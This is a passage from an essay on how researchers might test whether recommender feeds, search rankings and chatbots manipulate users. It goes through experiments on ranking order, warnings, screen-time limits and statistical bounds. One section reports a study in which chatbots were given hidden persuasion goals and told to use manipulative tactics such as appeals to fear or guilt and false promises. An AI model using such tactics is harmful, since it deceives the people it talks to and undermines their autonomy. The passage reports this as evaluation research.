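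Overall, the engagement ranking did slightly better than a feed with no ranking, which doesn't support Brown's claim of misalignment by design. The result for political tweets supports a narrower version of the claim. Both differences are small by the usual convention, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users in general.

The researchers then built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets that person had most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may therefore endorse some of the one-sidedness that critics blame on algorithms. Or they may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from, since there were only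 about twenty tweets per person and the algorithm had picked half of them.

These ratings measure what users think of posts, not what they think of how they have changed. A user made angrier by two years of angry tweets might now want to see more of them, and would then count as satisfied.

According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans in a 2026 poll preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. People don't always use the feed they say they prefer. Most participants in the 2023 experiment on X started out on the algorithmic feed, but some of them may have just kept the default setting.

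YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 American adults, covers social media as a whole. 35% of respondents said social media had a positive effect on their own lives and 30% said it had a negative one, compared with 55% and 9% for television. Social media has more dissatisfied users than television does, but the survey had no question about whether the way a feed orders posts is to blame.

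### Asking again after an explanation

Suppose Nadia says in June that she is glad of her new interest in fasting. The investigator could tell her that the feed showed her four times as many fasting videos as before because viewers with similar histories had finished them, and that nobody had checked whether the videos were accurate. If she then wishes she had never become interested, her earlier approval depended on not knowing this.

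Researchers would do better to give this explanation only to a random half of participants, and to give the others an equally long and detailed explanation of something irrelevant, such as how the app stores its videos. Some people change their answer simply because someone asks them twice, or because they think the researcher expects them to. The difference between the groups would show how much the explanation itself changed people's answers.

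The explanation also has to be correct. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and begins to avoid her conservative relatives. But the software may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, so the conservative side she is rejecting may not exist. Telling her only that "users like you" engaged with such posts would not help, because she still wouldn't know whether she resembled those users in how she behaved or in where she lived.

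Brown notes that engineers can't yet explain the most complex recommenders to their users, but an experimenter can at least tell people how many more posts of a particular kind the ranking showed them.

Some people would approve of the change even after a full explanation. Hao, another of Brown's examples, is a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman. He notices how much LGBTQ+ content is in his feed and decides to explore that side of himself. If he later learned that these posts too were there because of his neighbourhood, he might not mind, since he already knew he was bisexual and the posts had only prompted him to think about what it meant to him.

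### What people pay for and limit

Many people say they want to use their phones less, but they can say so without giving anything up. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022) tested whether people would act on this wish. The paper defines a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen for oneself in advance, so it tests endorsement by comparing people's behaviour with their own earlier wishes.

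In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. Everyone installed an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random group could also use it to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and which most people could not override immediately. Although nobody paid them to, 78% of this group set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access.

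In a separate random assignment, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. This suggests that part of their use was habit, because using the apps one week made them more likely to use them the next.

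The study's best-known estimate, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day, comes from an economic model. The limits directly reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and the model adds the further reduction that would follow as the habit weakened. The model relies on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to price. The measured 16% is therefore more secure, although it could be too low if the limits did not fully remove self-control problems.

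Individual participants also differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect that only offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. However, the estimate rose when they reweighted the sample to resemble the American population.

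All of this evidence concerns the whole product, and the figures include web browsers. A participant who limited Facebook may have wanted to spend less time reading messages from friends or arguing in groups. The experiment is evidence of misalignment, as Brown says, but it doesn't show that recommendation algorithms caused the misalignment.

The policy brief distinguishes addictive features, which people would rather not have if they chose in advance, from features that are merely engaging. Researchers could apply this distinction to ranking by having people choose today which feed they will get tomorrow, while still letting them switch then. If many people chose the chronological feed in advance and then switched back to the algorithmic one, that would be evidence of a self-control problem with the ranking itself.

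People may also dislike a platform's existence and still choose to use it. The brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. Users were willing to pay to have the platforms deactivated across their campus for four weeks. But according to Brookings (2026), the research institute that published the brief, almost all users in the sample were also willing to pay for access as things stood.

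These answers are consistent because a popular platform can harm people who stay off it. Suppose Nadia would want $40 to leave Instagram for a month while everyone else stayed, but would pay $10 for everyone on campus to leave, including her. Let U be the value to her of using Instagram while others use it, and N the value of staying off it while they do. A campus without Instagram counts as zero. Then

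U − N = 40 and 0 − U = 10

so U is −10 and N is −50. Instagram makes her $10 worse off if she uses it and $50 worse off if she doesn't. An economist who asked only what she would accept to leave would conclude that Instagram was worth $40 to her. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found the same pattern for TikTok and Instagram. Their estimate of users' welfare was positive by the standard measure, but negative once they counted the harm to people who stay off.

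This is a good reason to doubt that people are better off with a product just because they would pay for it, but it is weak evidence of manipulation. Nadia sensibly uses Instagram because her friends do, and she might endorse her choice while wishing that they all had a different one to make. A messaging app that recommended nothing could trap people in the same way. The experiment is therefore about the whole product, and mostly about the social pressure around it.

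### Autonomy at six levels

Nadia may approve of every video she watches and still regret the evening. *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, by Calvo, Peters and colleagues, offers a way to organise such mixed reactions, using a model called METUX ("Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience"). The model is based on self-determination theory, a psychological theory that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others to do well. Autonomy here means acting willingly and in line with one's own goals and values, so someone who willingly relies on others can still be autonomous.

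METUX assesses autonomy at six levels. The table gives some of Calvo and colleagues' examples for YouTube.

| Level | What it covers | How YouTube might support autonomy | How it might undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Why someone starts using the product | Most people come willingly, to learn or for entertainment | Some video makers feel they have to use it because it dominates the market |
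| Interface | Buttons, menus and settings | Users can skip back ten seconds or adjust the data behind their recommendations | Videos play automatically unless the user turns this off |
| Tasks | Particular things people do with it | Searching, and subscribing to channels | Clickbait leads people to watch things they didn't intend to, and recommendations narrow their options |
| Behaviour | The wider activity those tasks serve | People can teach themselves, or share their work | Attempts to increase engagement raise the risk of overuse |
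| Life | The effect on someone's life as a whole | A viewer takes up yoga, or earns a living from videos | Some viewers become radicalised or pick up dangerous habits |
| Society | Effects beyond the individual user | People find others like themselves and organise | Disinformation spreads quickly |

An influence can support autonomy at one level and undermine it at another. In one example, a student is watching a lecture on YouTube for a class when a recommended video catches his attention, and he forgets why he came. He may have clicked willingly and enjoyed the video, but at the level of behaviour he has stopped doing what he set out to do. An investigator who asked him only about the video would record approval and miss any regret about how he spent the afternoon.

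Klenk cites this YouTube analysis as an example of research on the output side. The chapter does study the output side, but it reports no new data from users, and most entries in the table are possibilities that someone would have to investigate. The chapter's description of viewers who soon see little but one extreme position also fits poorly with the later bot experiment, in which YouTube's recommendations did not lead to more extreme videos.

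The model is practical because psychologists have already tested questionnaires for measuring autonomy, and researchers can use them at most of these levels. Calvo and colleagues describe a study of fitness trackers in which users' autonomous motivation fell over eight weeks, apparently because the devices made them feel competitive, guilty and under pressure. Researchers could give similar questionnaires to people randomly assigned to different feeds.

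A questionnaire about feeling autonomous won't detect every loss of autonomy. Calvo and colleagues acknowledge that a YouTube viewer who doesn't know how biased the selection of videos is will probably feel highly autonomous. Their working definition of autonomy therefore also requires that nobody has deceived the person, but users often can't report whether they have been deceived.

### When the influence also produces the approval

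Ruth stands by her belief that the election was stolen. But an influence strong enough to give her that belief could also lead her to approve of holding it. If so, the investigator must explain her approval too, and can hardly treat it as evidence that the influence was harmless. Vasanti's acceptance of abuse raised a similar problem for theories of autonomy.

The force of this objection depends on how often manipulated people approve of what happened to them. Suppose an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that a user was manipulated or not. Suppose also that 80% of manipulated users would approve of the change, compared with 90% of the others. (All these numbers are invented.) If the user approves, the probability of manipulation becomes

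0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9) = 47%

so the investigator has learned almost nothing. If the user disapproves, it becomes 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. Disapproval would be somewhat more informative, but still far from proof.

YouGov's poll may contain an example. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. If so, the algorithm partly caused their preference for it. But people who already like algorithmic feeds may use social media more. Age might also explain the pattern, since the same article reports that it is strongly linked to the preference for chronological feeds, and heavy users might be younger. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to an algorithmic or chronological feed for several months and then ask which they would choose. If those given the algorithmic feed chose it more often than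 the others did, using it had increased their approval.

Asking beforehand avoids part of the problem, because a feed can't have produced an answer that Nadia gave before she used it. Ashton and Franklin warn that a recommender could still get around a rule to respect meta-preferences by changing the meta-preferences first. To guard against this, the investigator has to compare her tastes in June with her wishes in March, not her wishes in June. This comparison doesn't help if earlier recommenders had influenced her wishes before March, which is likely for anyone who has used social media for years.

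A person's earlier wishes are not always decisive either, because people can welcome a discovery they would never have asked for. Brown discusses Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". Even if she had been asked beforehand and had expressed no wish to explore her sexuality, it would still be strange to call the outcome manipulated. On Brown's account, the recommendations prompted her to ask a question about herself, and she answered it.

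If users still approve after an accurate explanation of how the recommender influenced them, their approval is better evidence than approval without one, since it can't depend on ignorance of that influence. It still isn't conclusive, because Ruth might reply that the videos convinced her because they were true, and that it makes no difference why YouTube showed them to her. She could be right if the video were a good documentary, but she would probably say the same about a bad one.

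Researchers could test how well such explanations work by trying them in cases where they already know the influence was misleading. In the television experiments, for instance, the experimenters had invented the predicted ratings, so they could tell participants this and ask them to rate the episode again. If most people's ratings moved back towards those of the control group, an explanation would be a reasonably sensitive test for this kind of influence. If few people's ratings did, approval after an explanation would be weak evidence of endorsement, even in a simple case like this.

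The investigator can also look at how the change came about, as Christman's theory requires, instead of relying on whether the person now says she approves of it. Viewing records might show that Nadia watched most of the fasting videos after midnight, or that she repeatedly pressed a button to see fewer of them, with no effect. Or they might show that she searched for criticism of fasting and watched that too. Because records don't show what she was thinking, they are more useful for checking her account than for replacing it.

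### Regret without manipulation

Treating regret as proof of manipulation would be the opposite mistake. People can regret staying up to finish a novel without the novelist having manipulated them. In the survey for the screen-time experiment, social media and smartphones were among the five activities that most people thought they did too much or too little. The other three were exercise, saving for retirement and eating unhealthy food. Companies do encourage people to eat badly, but manipulation is rarely needed to explain why people skip exercise.

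People can also regret some of their use of a product and still value it. Allcott and colleagues estimate in their brief that self-control problems cost the average user about $4.62 over three weeks, and stress that people can overuse a product and still get a lot out of it. The payments to use social media less improved an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. They had no statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

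To find out how much regretted use the ranking causes, researchers could ask people how long they want to spend on a platform each day, and only then randomly assign them a feed. The outcome would be how far they exceed their own plan:

effect of the ranking = average excess with the algorithmic feed − average excess with the chronological feed

If everyone planned on 30 minutes, and people spent an average of 50 with the algorithmic feed and 42 with the chronological one, they would exceed their plans by an average of 20 and 12 minutes. The ranking would account for 8 of the 20 extra minutes, since people would have gone over by 12 without it. People might welcome even those 8 minutes if the algorithmic feed was better than they had expected when they planned. The researchers could check by asking them the next morning whether they wanted to change the plan or the feed.

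## Testing whether users responded to reasons

Ruth might approve of her belief about the election however she came to hold it. Researchers can test more directly whether reasons produced such a belief by showing people the same items in a different order, telling them about the influence, or changing the quality of the evidence in the items. If opinions change with the order but not with the quality of the evidence, something other than the items' merits is probably shaping them.

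### The same pages in a different order

The best-known experiments on ranking order used a search engine rather than a feed. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five of them in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to the US Senate.

In the four American experiments, participants read short biographies of the two candidates in Australia's 2010 election and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine, which gave everyone the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to Julia Gillard first, another saw those most favourable to Tony Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Afterwards everyone chose a candidate again. The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 election. Its participants were undecided voters, split into three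 groups that each saw an order favouring a different candidate.

| Experiment | People | Increase in supporters of the favoured candidate | The same increase in percentage points | Showed awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, undisguised bias | 102 | 48.4% | 22 | 25% |
| San Diego, light disguise | 102 | 63.3% | 28 | 15% |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 102 | 36.7% | 16 | 0% |
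| United States, online, stronger disguise | 2,100 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 8.6% |
| India | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 0.5% |

The disguise consisted of moving one page that favoured the other candidate onto the first screen of results.

Epstein and Robertson reported the relative increases, which sound larger than the changes in percentage points. In the online American experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people in the two biased groups supported the favoured candidate before searching and 961 did afterwards. The number of supporters rose by 37.1%, which is an increase of 18.6 percentage points in their share of the two groups. The effect is still large. After searching, 70% of the people shown the pro-Gillard order chose Gillard, compared with 54% of the control group and 33% of the people shown the pro-Abbott order.

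The San Diego figures are much less reliable. In the first experiment, the number of Gillard supporters rose from 8 to 22 in the group whose results favoured her, while the number of Abbott supporters rose only from 23 to 24 in the group whose results favoured him. Gillard started with unusually few supporters in her group, so some of her gain may have been a return to a more typical level.

The laboratory election also differed from a real one in that the Americans knew almost nothing about the Australian candidates, had no campaign to follow, and answered the final questions immediately after searching. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might be temporary. In the online experiment, it was about half as large among people who said they knew the candidates well (19.3% against 38.7%). It was smaller still in India, where voters knew the candidates and were in the middle of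 a campaign.

Epstein and Robertson suggest that the Indian figure would have been 19.8% rather than 10.6% without 56 people who reacted against the bias. The higher figure matches what results from removing everyone who switched away from the favoured candidate. Removing them but keeping everyone who switched towards the candidate is bound to increase the effect, so 10.6% is the figure to use.

Later experiments have found the same basic result, though most of them were Epstein's own. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) found that support for the favoured view rose by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on the origins of homosexuality among people who had said they held no strong beliefs about the topic. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* tested the order of YouTube videos, which is closer to what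 a recommender does, and found a 51.5% increase in votes for the favoured candidate.

None of this shows that people ignored the reasons they were given. Participants in the online American experiment spent about five minutes searching on average, which isn't enough time to read 30 web pages, so the order of the pages affected which ones they read. Someone who reads four pages praising Gillard and then prefers her may have weighed everything she read sensibly. To find out whether the order has any other effect, researchers would have to get everyone to read all the pages.

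### When following a ranking is reasonable

A high position normally indicates that a search result is relevant, so people may have good grounds for preferring it. Epstein points out that most searches are for simple facts, such as the name of a state's governor, and that the correct answer always appears at the top. He compares users to rats in a Skinner box (a cage in which psychologists train animals with rewards), but a sensible person would also learn from these searches to trust the top results. Someone who then trusts a biased ranking of political pages has misplaced their trust rather than failed to reason.

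Epstein has some evidence that trust in rankings matters. In one experiment, he first gave people lists in which the answers to simple questions appeared in random positions, and politically biased rankings then had less effect on them. The result doesn't distinguish reasoning from habit, because a conditioned habit would also weaken once it stopped being rewarded. It does suggest that the effect depends on what people have learned about rankings, not only on a fixed tendency to favour whatever comes first.

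People may choose the top search result without trusting it more. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024) showed 3,196 people ten search results for a question about Covid-19, with the accurate results in random order. Participants clicked on the result they would use to answer the question and rated the trustworthiness of one or more results. Each step down the list cut the odds of a click on an accurate result by 16%, but trust ratings did not vary with position.

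The simplest explanation is convenience. If all ten results look good, taking the first suitable one saves time and has no downside. This habit is harder to defend when the top result is worse than the rest. Williams-Ceci and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people tended to click high-ranked results even when independent judges had rated them the least relevant.

The finding on trust is slightly less certain than it looks, because the analysis compared clicked results only with other clicked results, and unclicked results only with other unclicked ones. People may click the top result despite some doubts, but click the ninth only if it looks especially reliable. If so, the comparison would make lower results seem more trustworthy, and could hide a real tendency to trust higher ones.

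At least three explanations of a position effect are therefore possible, and they predict different results in two further experiments.

| Why position affects opinions | If everyone reads every item | If people know that the order is random |
|---|---|---|
| People read only the top items, and weigh what they read | The effect disappears | The effect remains unless they read further down |
| People take a high position as a sign of quality | The effect remains | The effect disappears |
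| The first items make the strongest impression, whatever their merits | The effect remains | The effect remains |

Only the last of these clearly involves something other than reasons changing people's minds. An experiment in which everyone read every item, in an order they knew to be random, would isolate it.

It is also easier to justify trusting a search engine's ranking than a feed's. YouTube puts a video near the top of Ruth's home page largely because it predicts that she will watch it. If she took the position as a sign that the video was accurate, she was responding to something she mistook for a reason. She would then be responsive to reasons in a limited sense, but she might still have been manipulated if manipulation is covert steering through a weakness.

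### Telling people about the influence

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the search experiment with warnings in the days before the British election of May 2015. The 3,600 participants, most of them American, researched David Cameron and Ed Miliband. A third got no warning. Another third saw a banner at the top of the results stating whether the ranking was biased and towards whom. The rest saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured.

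Without a warning, the biased rankings increased the number of people supporting the favoured candidate by 39.0%. The banner reduced the increase to 22.1%, and the banner with labels reduced it to 13.8%. Much of the original effect therefore depended on people not knowing about the bias, but some of it remained despite an explicit warning.

The labels also led participants to spend more time on lower-ranked pages, especially from the sixteenth result onwards, where the pages began to favour the other candidate. Part of the reduction may therefore have come from reading the other side's arguments rather than from resisting the ranking.

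This experiment also shows a serious problem with the awareness figures. Only 21.5% of people who saw the banner counted as aware of the bias, although it was written at the top of their screen. The figure was 23.4% with the labels and 8.1% with no warning. The researchers counted people as aware only if they said that something about the results had bothered them and then described it with a word such as "biased" or "slanted", so people who noticed the bias but didn't mind it counted as unaware. The 0.5% in India and the 0% in San Diego are therefore poor evidence that the bias was invisible.

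Epstein and colleagues avoided asking people directly whether they had noticed a bias because some might say yes even if they hadn't. Carroll and colleagues raise the same worry in their paper on manipulation by AI systems, and add that people may be mistaken about how a system works. One remedy is to ask everyone the direct question, including people who saw a balanced ranking. If 60% of those who saw the biased ranking and 40% of those who saw the balanced one say that the results favoured one side, the 20-point difference is a better measure of detection than either figure alone.

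Among people who saw no warning, those who counted as aware of the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others did (67.9% against 36.8%). This difference does not show that awareness makes people more vulnerable, because the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed the bias. They did randomly assign the warnings, which made people less vulnerable.

Experiments have often found that nudges still influence people who have been told about them. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues told people about a preselected option on a hypothetical form about end-of-life care. Some were told before they filled in the form, and others were told afterwards and could change their answers. The preselected option still influenced their choices.

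Such results suggest that the influence doesn't need to be hidden to work. If Ruth formed the same belief after understanding exactly how YouTube chose her videos, its influence on her was not covert. That would clear YouTube of manipulating her only if manipulation has to be covert, which Klenk denies. An effect can also survive a warning because people read it without understanding how the influence works on them, or because they know about the influence and still find the arguments good.

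A warning that weakens an effect does not prove that the effect was manipulative, because a warning can make people discount good reasons along with bad ones. In the third of their Covid-19 experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues put a banner above the results saying that the sources' reputations were unknown, and people then trusted accurate results less. Researchers can check for this by showing the same warning above a fair and accurate list. If it reduces people's confidence there by just as much, it has made them generally suspicious rather than exposed a particular trick.

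### Better and worse evidence in the same place

Changing the evidence is the most direct test of whether people respond to it. Researchers could put a video about election fraud in the same position in everyone's feed, but randomly give half of the viewers a version that cites court records and the other half a version that cites an anonymous rumour. The presenter, length and tone should stay the same. Then

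responsiveness = share convinced by the stronger version − share convinced by the weaker version

If 40% of viewers believe the version with stronger evidence and 15% believe the version with weaker evidence, the quality of the evidence made a difference of 25 percentage points. If 40% believe each version, it made no difference.

The viewers must be able to recognise the difference in quality. Someone who believes a skilful forgery may be reasoning well from false evidence. Her failure to spot it would show that she had been deceived, but not that she was indifferent to evidence.

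Williams-Ceci and colleagues came close to this test when they replaced one of the top three results with misinformation. Only 2.6% of the people who saw it clicked on it, far fewer than clicked on accurate results in the same positions. A high position evidently isn't enough to make people click on any result. But the researchers had picked false claims that people in earlier tests could recognise as false, including some as blatant as "Covid is a hoax". The result is much weaker evidence about how people respond to subtle falsehoods, and some participants may have rejected the claims because of conflicts with their existing beliefs.

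Warnings, too, seem to work better when they contain reasons. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludolph and others on searches about vaccination. A general warning about misleading information had little or no effect on people's knowledge and attitudes unless it came with factual information they could understand.

Research on chatbots provides more evidence that facts persuade people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) summarises two large projects from 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of factual information in a chatbot's replies affected persuasion more than personalisation or model size did. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

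This makes it less likely that chatbots persuade people mainly through psychological tricks. However, a reply can contain many factual claims and still be a poor argument, because the claims may be false, irrelevant or one-sided. To test properly whether users respond to reasons, researchers would have to keep the number of claims the same and vary how well those claims supported the conclusion.

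### Do manipulative tactics work?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured a chatbot's tactics and its success separately. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In the investment and supplement experiments, the chatbot was in effect a conversational recommender, since it tried to steer people towards one of two invented funds or supplements.

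The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first read cards with one-sided information. The second talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. The third talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The researchers then measured whether people strengthened their initial opinion or changed sides, and whether they would act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a payment.

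For the conversations about public policy, another language model checked every reply for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and maligning other people. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both chatbots changed people's opinions on policy more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly from each other, even though one used the tactics in more than three times as many replies.

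The results on other topics were mixed. In the investment experiments, the chatbot with manipulative instructions strengthened more people's opinions, but it was not significantly better at getting people to change sides or commit money. On supplements, it got more people to change sides than the other chatbot or the cards did. So a chatbot that uses more manipulative tactics is sometimes more successful, but one can't infer its success from the number of tactics.

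The tactics themselves could still have an effect. The instructions changed whole conversations, and a chatbot that fills its replies with appeals to guilt and fear may have less room for arguments. Any persuasive effect of the tactics could then have offset the weaker arguments.

Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual conversations. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's view when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it had maligned others or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. A chatbot might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, in which case the resistance would have led to the tactic.

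Even when a manipulative tactic and a change of opinion occur in the same conversation, the tactic may not have caused the change. The chatbot might have appealed to someone's fear and also given her a good argument, and the argument might have convinced her. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it doesn't distinguish the effect of the tactic from the effect of the argument. The same problem would arise if users changed their minds after seeing a feed full of frightening posts.

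Researchers could separate the two by randomly varying both the tactic and the strength of the evidence. In a hypothetical example, strong evidence convinces 50% of people and weak evidence convinces 20% when there is no appeal to fear. With the appeal, strong evidence convinces 55% and weak evidence 50%. The appeal persuades more people in both cases, but more importantly, it cuts the difference between strong and weak evidence from 30 percentage points to 5. That would be good evidence that fear had made people less responsive to reasons.

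## Reading small, null and uneven results

Most experiments on recommenders report averages. Suppose 49.7% of people on an algorithmic feed hold some view, compared with 45% of similar people on a chronological one. It is tempting to conclude that the algorithm changed the minds of 4.7% of users, but that is only the smallest share it could have changed. (The gap matches the X experiment's result on policy priorities. The 45% is invented, because that outcome was a score with four possible values rather than a yes-or-no answer.)

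### How many people an average can hide

Let a be the share of users who would hold the view with either feed, and n the share who would hold it with neither. Let m be the share who would hold it only with the algorithm, and w the share who would hold it only without. If p₁ is the rate with the algorithm and p₀ the rate without it, then

p₁ = a + m and p₀ = a + w

Subtracting gives m = p₁ − p₀ + w. Since w can't be negative, m is at least p₁ − p₀, or zero if that difference is negative. Everyone in m holds the view with the algorithm, so m can't exceed p₁. None of them would hold it without the algorithm, so m can't exceed 1 − p₀ either. Therefore

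max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ m ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

In the example, the algorithm moved between 4.7% and 49.7% of users towards the view. The table shows the two extremes.

| Users who would hold the view | If as few as possible moved towards it | If as many as possible did |
|---|---|---|
| With either feed (a) | 45% | 0% |
| Only with the algorithm (m) | 4.7% | 49.7% |
| Only without it (w) | 0% | 45% |
| With neither (n) | 50.3% | 5.3% |

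The last column is far-fetched, because the algorithm would have had to persuade everyone who now holds the view and dissuade everyone who would otherwise have held it. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024), which uses the same bounds for the share of people a treatment harms, notes that they can be reached only in extreme cases. But randomisation can't narrow the bounds, because no experiment observes the same person with both feeds at once.

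Knowing more about the users can narrow the bounds. *What's the Harm?* (2022) calculates them separately for each kind of person and then combines them. Suppose half the users are Democrats, of whom 10% hold the view with either feed, and half are Republicans, among whom the algorithm raises the rate from 80% to 89.4%. The overall rates are still 45% and 49.7%. But at most 10% of the Democrats and 20% of the Republicans can have moved towards the view, so the upper bound for all users falls from 49.7% to 15%.

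The X experiment did have some yes-or-no outcomes. Taken at face value, its estimates imply that switching the algorithm on persuaded between 5.5% and 25.2% of people that the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, and between 7.4% and 40.9% to view Zelensky negatively.

### Whether one person owes a view to the algorithm

Now take a single user who has the algorithmic feed and holds the view. The chance that she would not have held it without the algorithm is m ÷ p₁, the share of holders who needed the algorithm to get there. Since m is at least p₁ − p₀,

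chance that she owes the view to the algorithm ≥ (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

which is 4.7 ÷ 49.7, or about 9.5%. If the algorithm pushed nobody the other way, w is zero and the chance is exactly 9.5%. Otherwise it is higher, and in this example it could be as high as 100%.

Epidemiologists call this fraction the excess risk ratio. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) points out that it measures what a cause is responsible for only under certain assumptions, which people rarely state. One of these is that the cause pushed nobody in the opposite direction. That assumption is doubtful for political persuasion. In the Indian search experiment, for instance, some voters seem to have reacted against the biased ranking.

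For the view that the Trump investigations were unacceptable, the fraction is about 22%. Sampling error makes this lower bound uncertain, and the ends of the reported confidence interval would put it at roughly 4% and 34%. All these figures are below the 50% required by a "more likely than not" standard of proof, but a low minimum doesn't show that the true chance is low. The calculation also averages over everyone who holds the view. In the example with two parties, the minimum is 10.5% for a Republican and zero for a Democrat.

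Outcomes with several ordered values, such as the policy-priority score, need more elaborate bounds, which *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives.

### What a null result rules out

A result that isn't statistically significant is compatible with no effect, but also with every other value in its confidence interval. When researchers switched off X's algorithm, the share of people who found the Trump investigations unacceptable fell by 1.0 percentage points. The 95% interval, estimated from the numbers of participants, runs from about −3.7 to 1.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both no change and a fall of three points.

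To judge whether a study could have found an effect, one needs its power, which is the probability of a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest effect they can detect that reliably is about 2.8 times the standard error, and for two groups of n people each

standard error = √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) ÷ n]

With 600 people in each group, roughly as in the switching-on half of the X experiment, and rates of 45% and 49.7%, the standard error is 2.9 points. A study of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 8 points or more, and it would have only a 37% chance of detecting a real effect of 4.7 points. Detecting that effect with 80% power would take about 1,770 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the sample needed, so detecting a one-point effect would take about 39,000 people per group.

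Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. With 600 people per group, an estimate has to reach about 5.6 points to be significant. If the true effect is 4.7 points, every significant estimate in the right direction will be too large. The single-question results from the X experiment may well be exaggerated for this reason.

The Meta experiment that demoted like-minded sources was much larger. Nyhan and colleagues calculated in advance that with 24,480 people they could detect a change of 1.6 points in vote choice. The formula above gives 1.8, and they presumably did slightly better by adjusting for what they already knew about each person. For affective polarisation, they could detect an effect of 0.019 standard deviations.

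An equivalence test checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, and conclude that the true effect is smaller only if the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Nyhan and colleagues used this method to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, although they had not planned the analysis in advance.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations may not be negligible. If attitudes follow a bell curve, multiplying a small shift in standard deviations by 0.4 gives the share of people it moves past the midpoint, so a shift of 0.12 would move almost 5% of users from one side to the other. One of the eight results was also weak evidence of no effect. The bounds for how consistently people favoured their own side's candidates ran from 0.001 to 0.111, so the data can't distinguish almost no effect from a fairly substantial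 one.

An average can also be near zero because opposite effects cancel. In the six-month trial that re-ranked feeds on three platforms, Stray and colleagues found that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Together these come to a fall of 0.25 minutes a day, and the increase on X doesn't show in that total.

When the opposing effects occur in different people, researchers can compare the spread of attitudes as well as the average. If hostility scores normally have a standard deviation of 20, a feed that makes half its users 10 points more hostile and the rest 10 points less, regardless of where they started, raises the standard deviation to 22.4. An unchanged spread doesn't rule out opposing effects, since people might have swapped places in the distribution. The method doesn't help with yes-or-no outcomes, because their average already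 determines their spread.

### When the effect is concentrated in a few people

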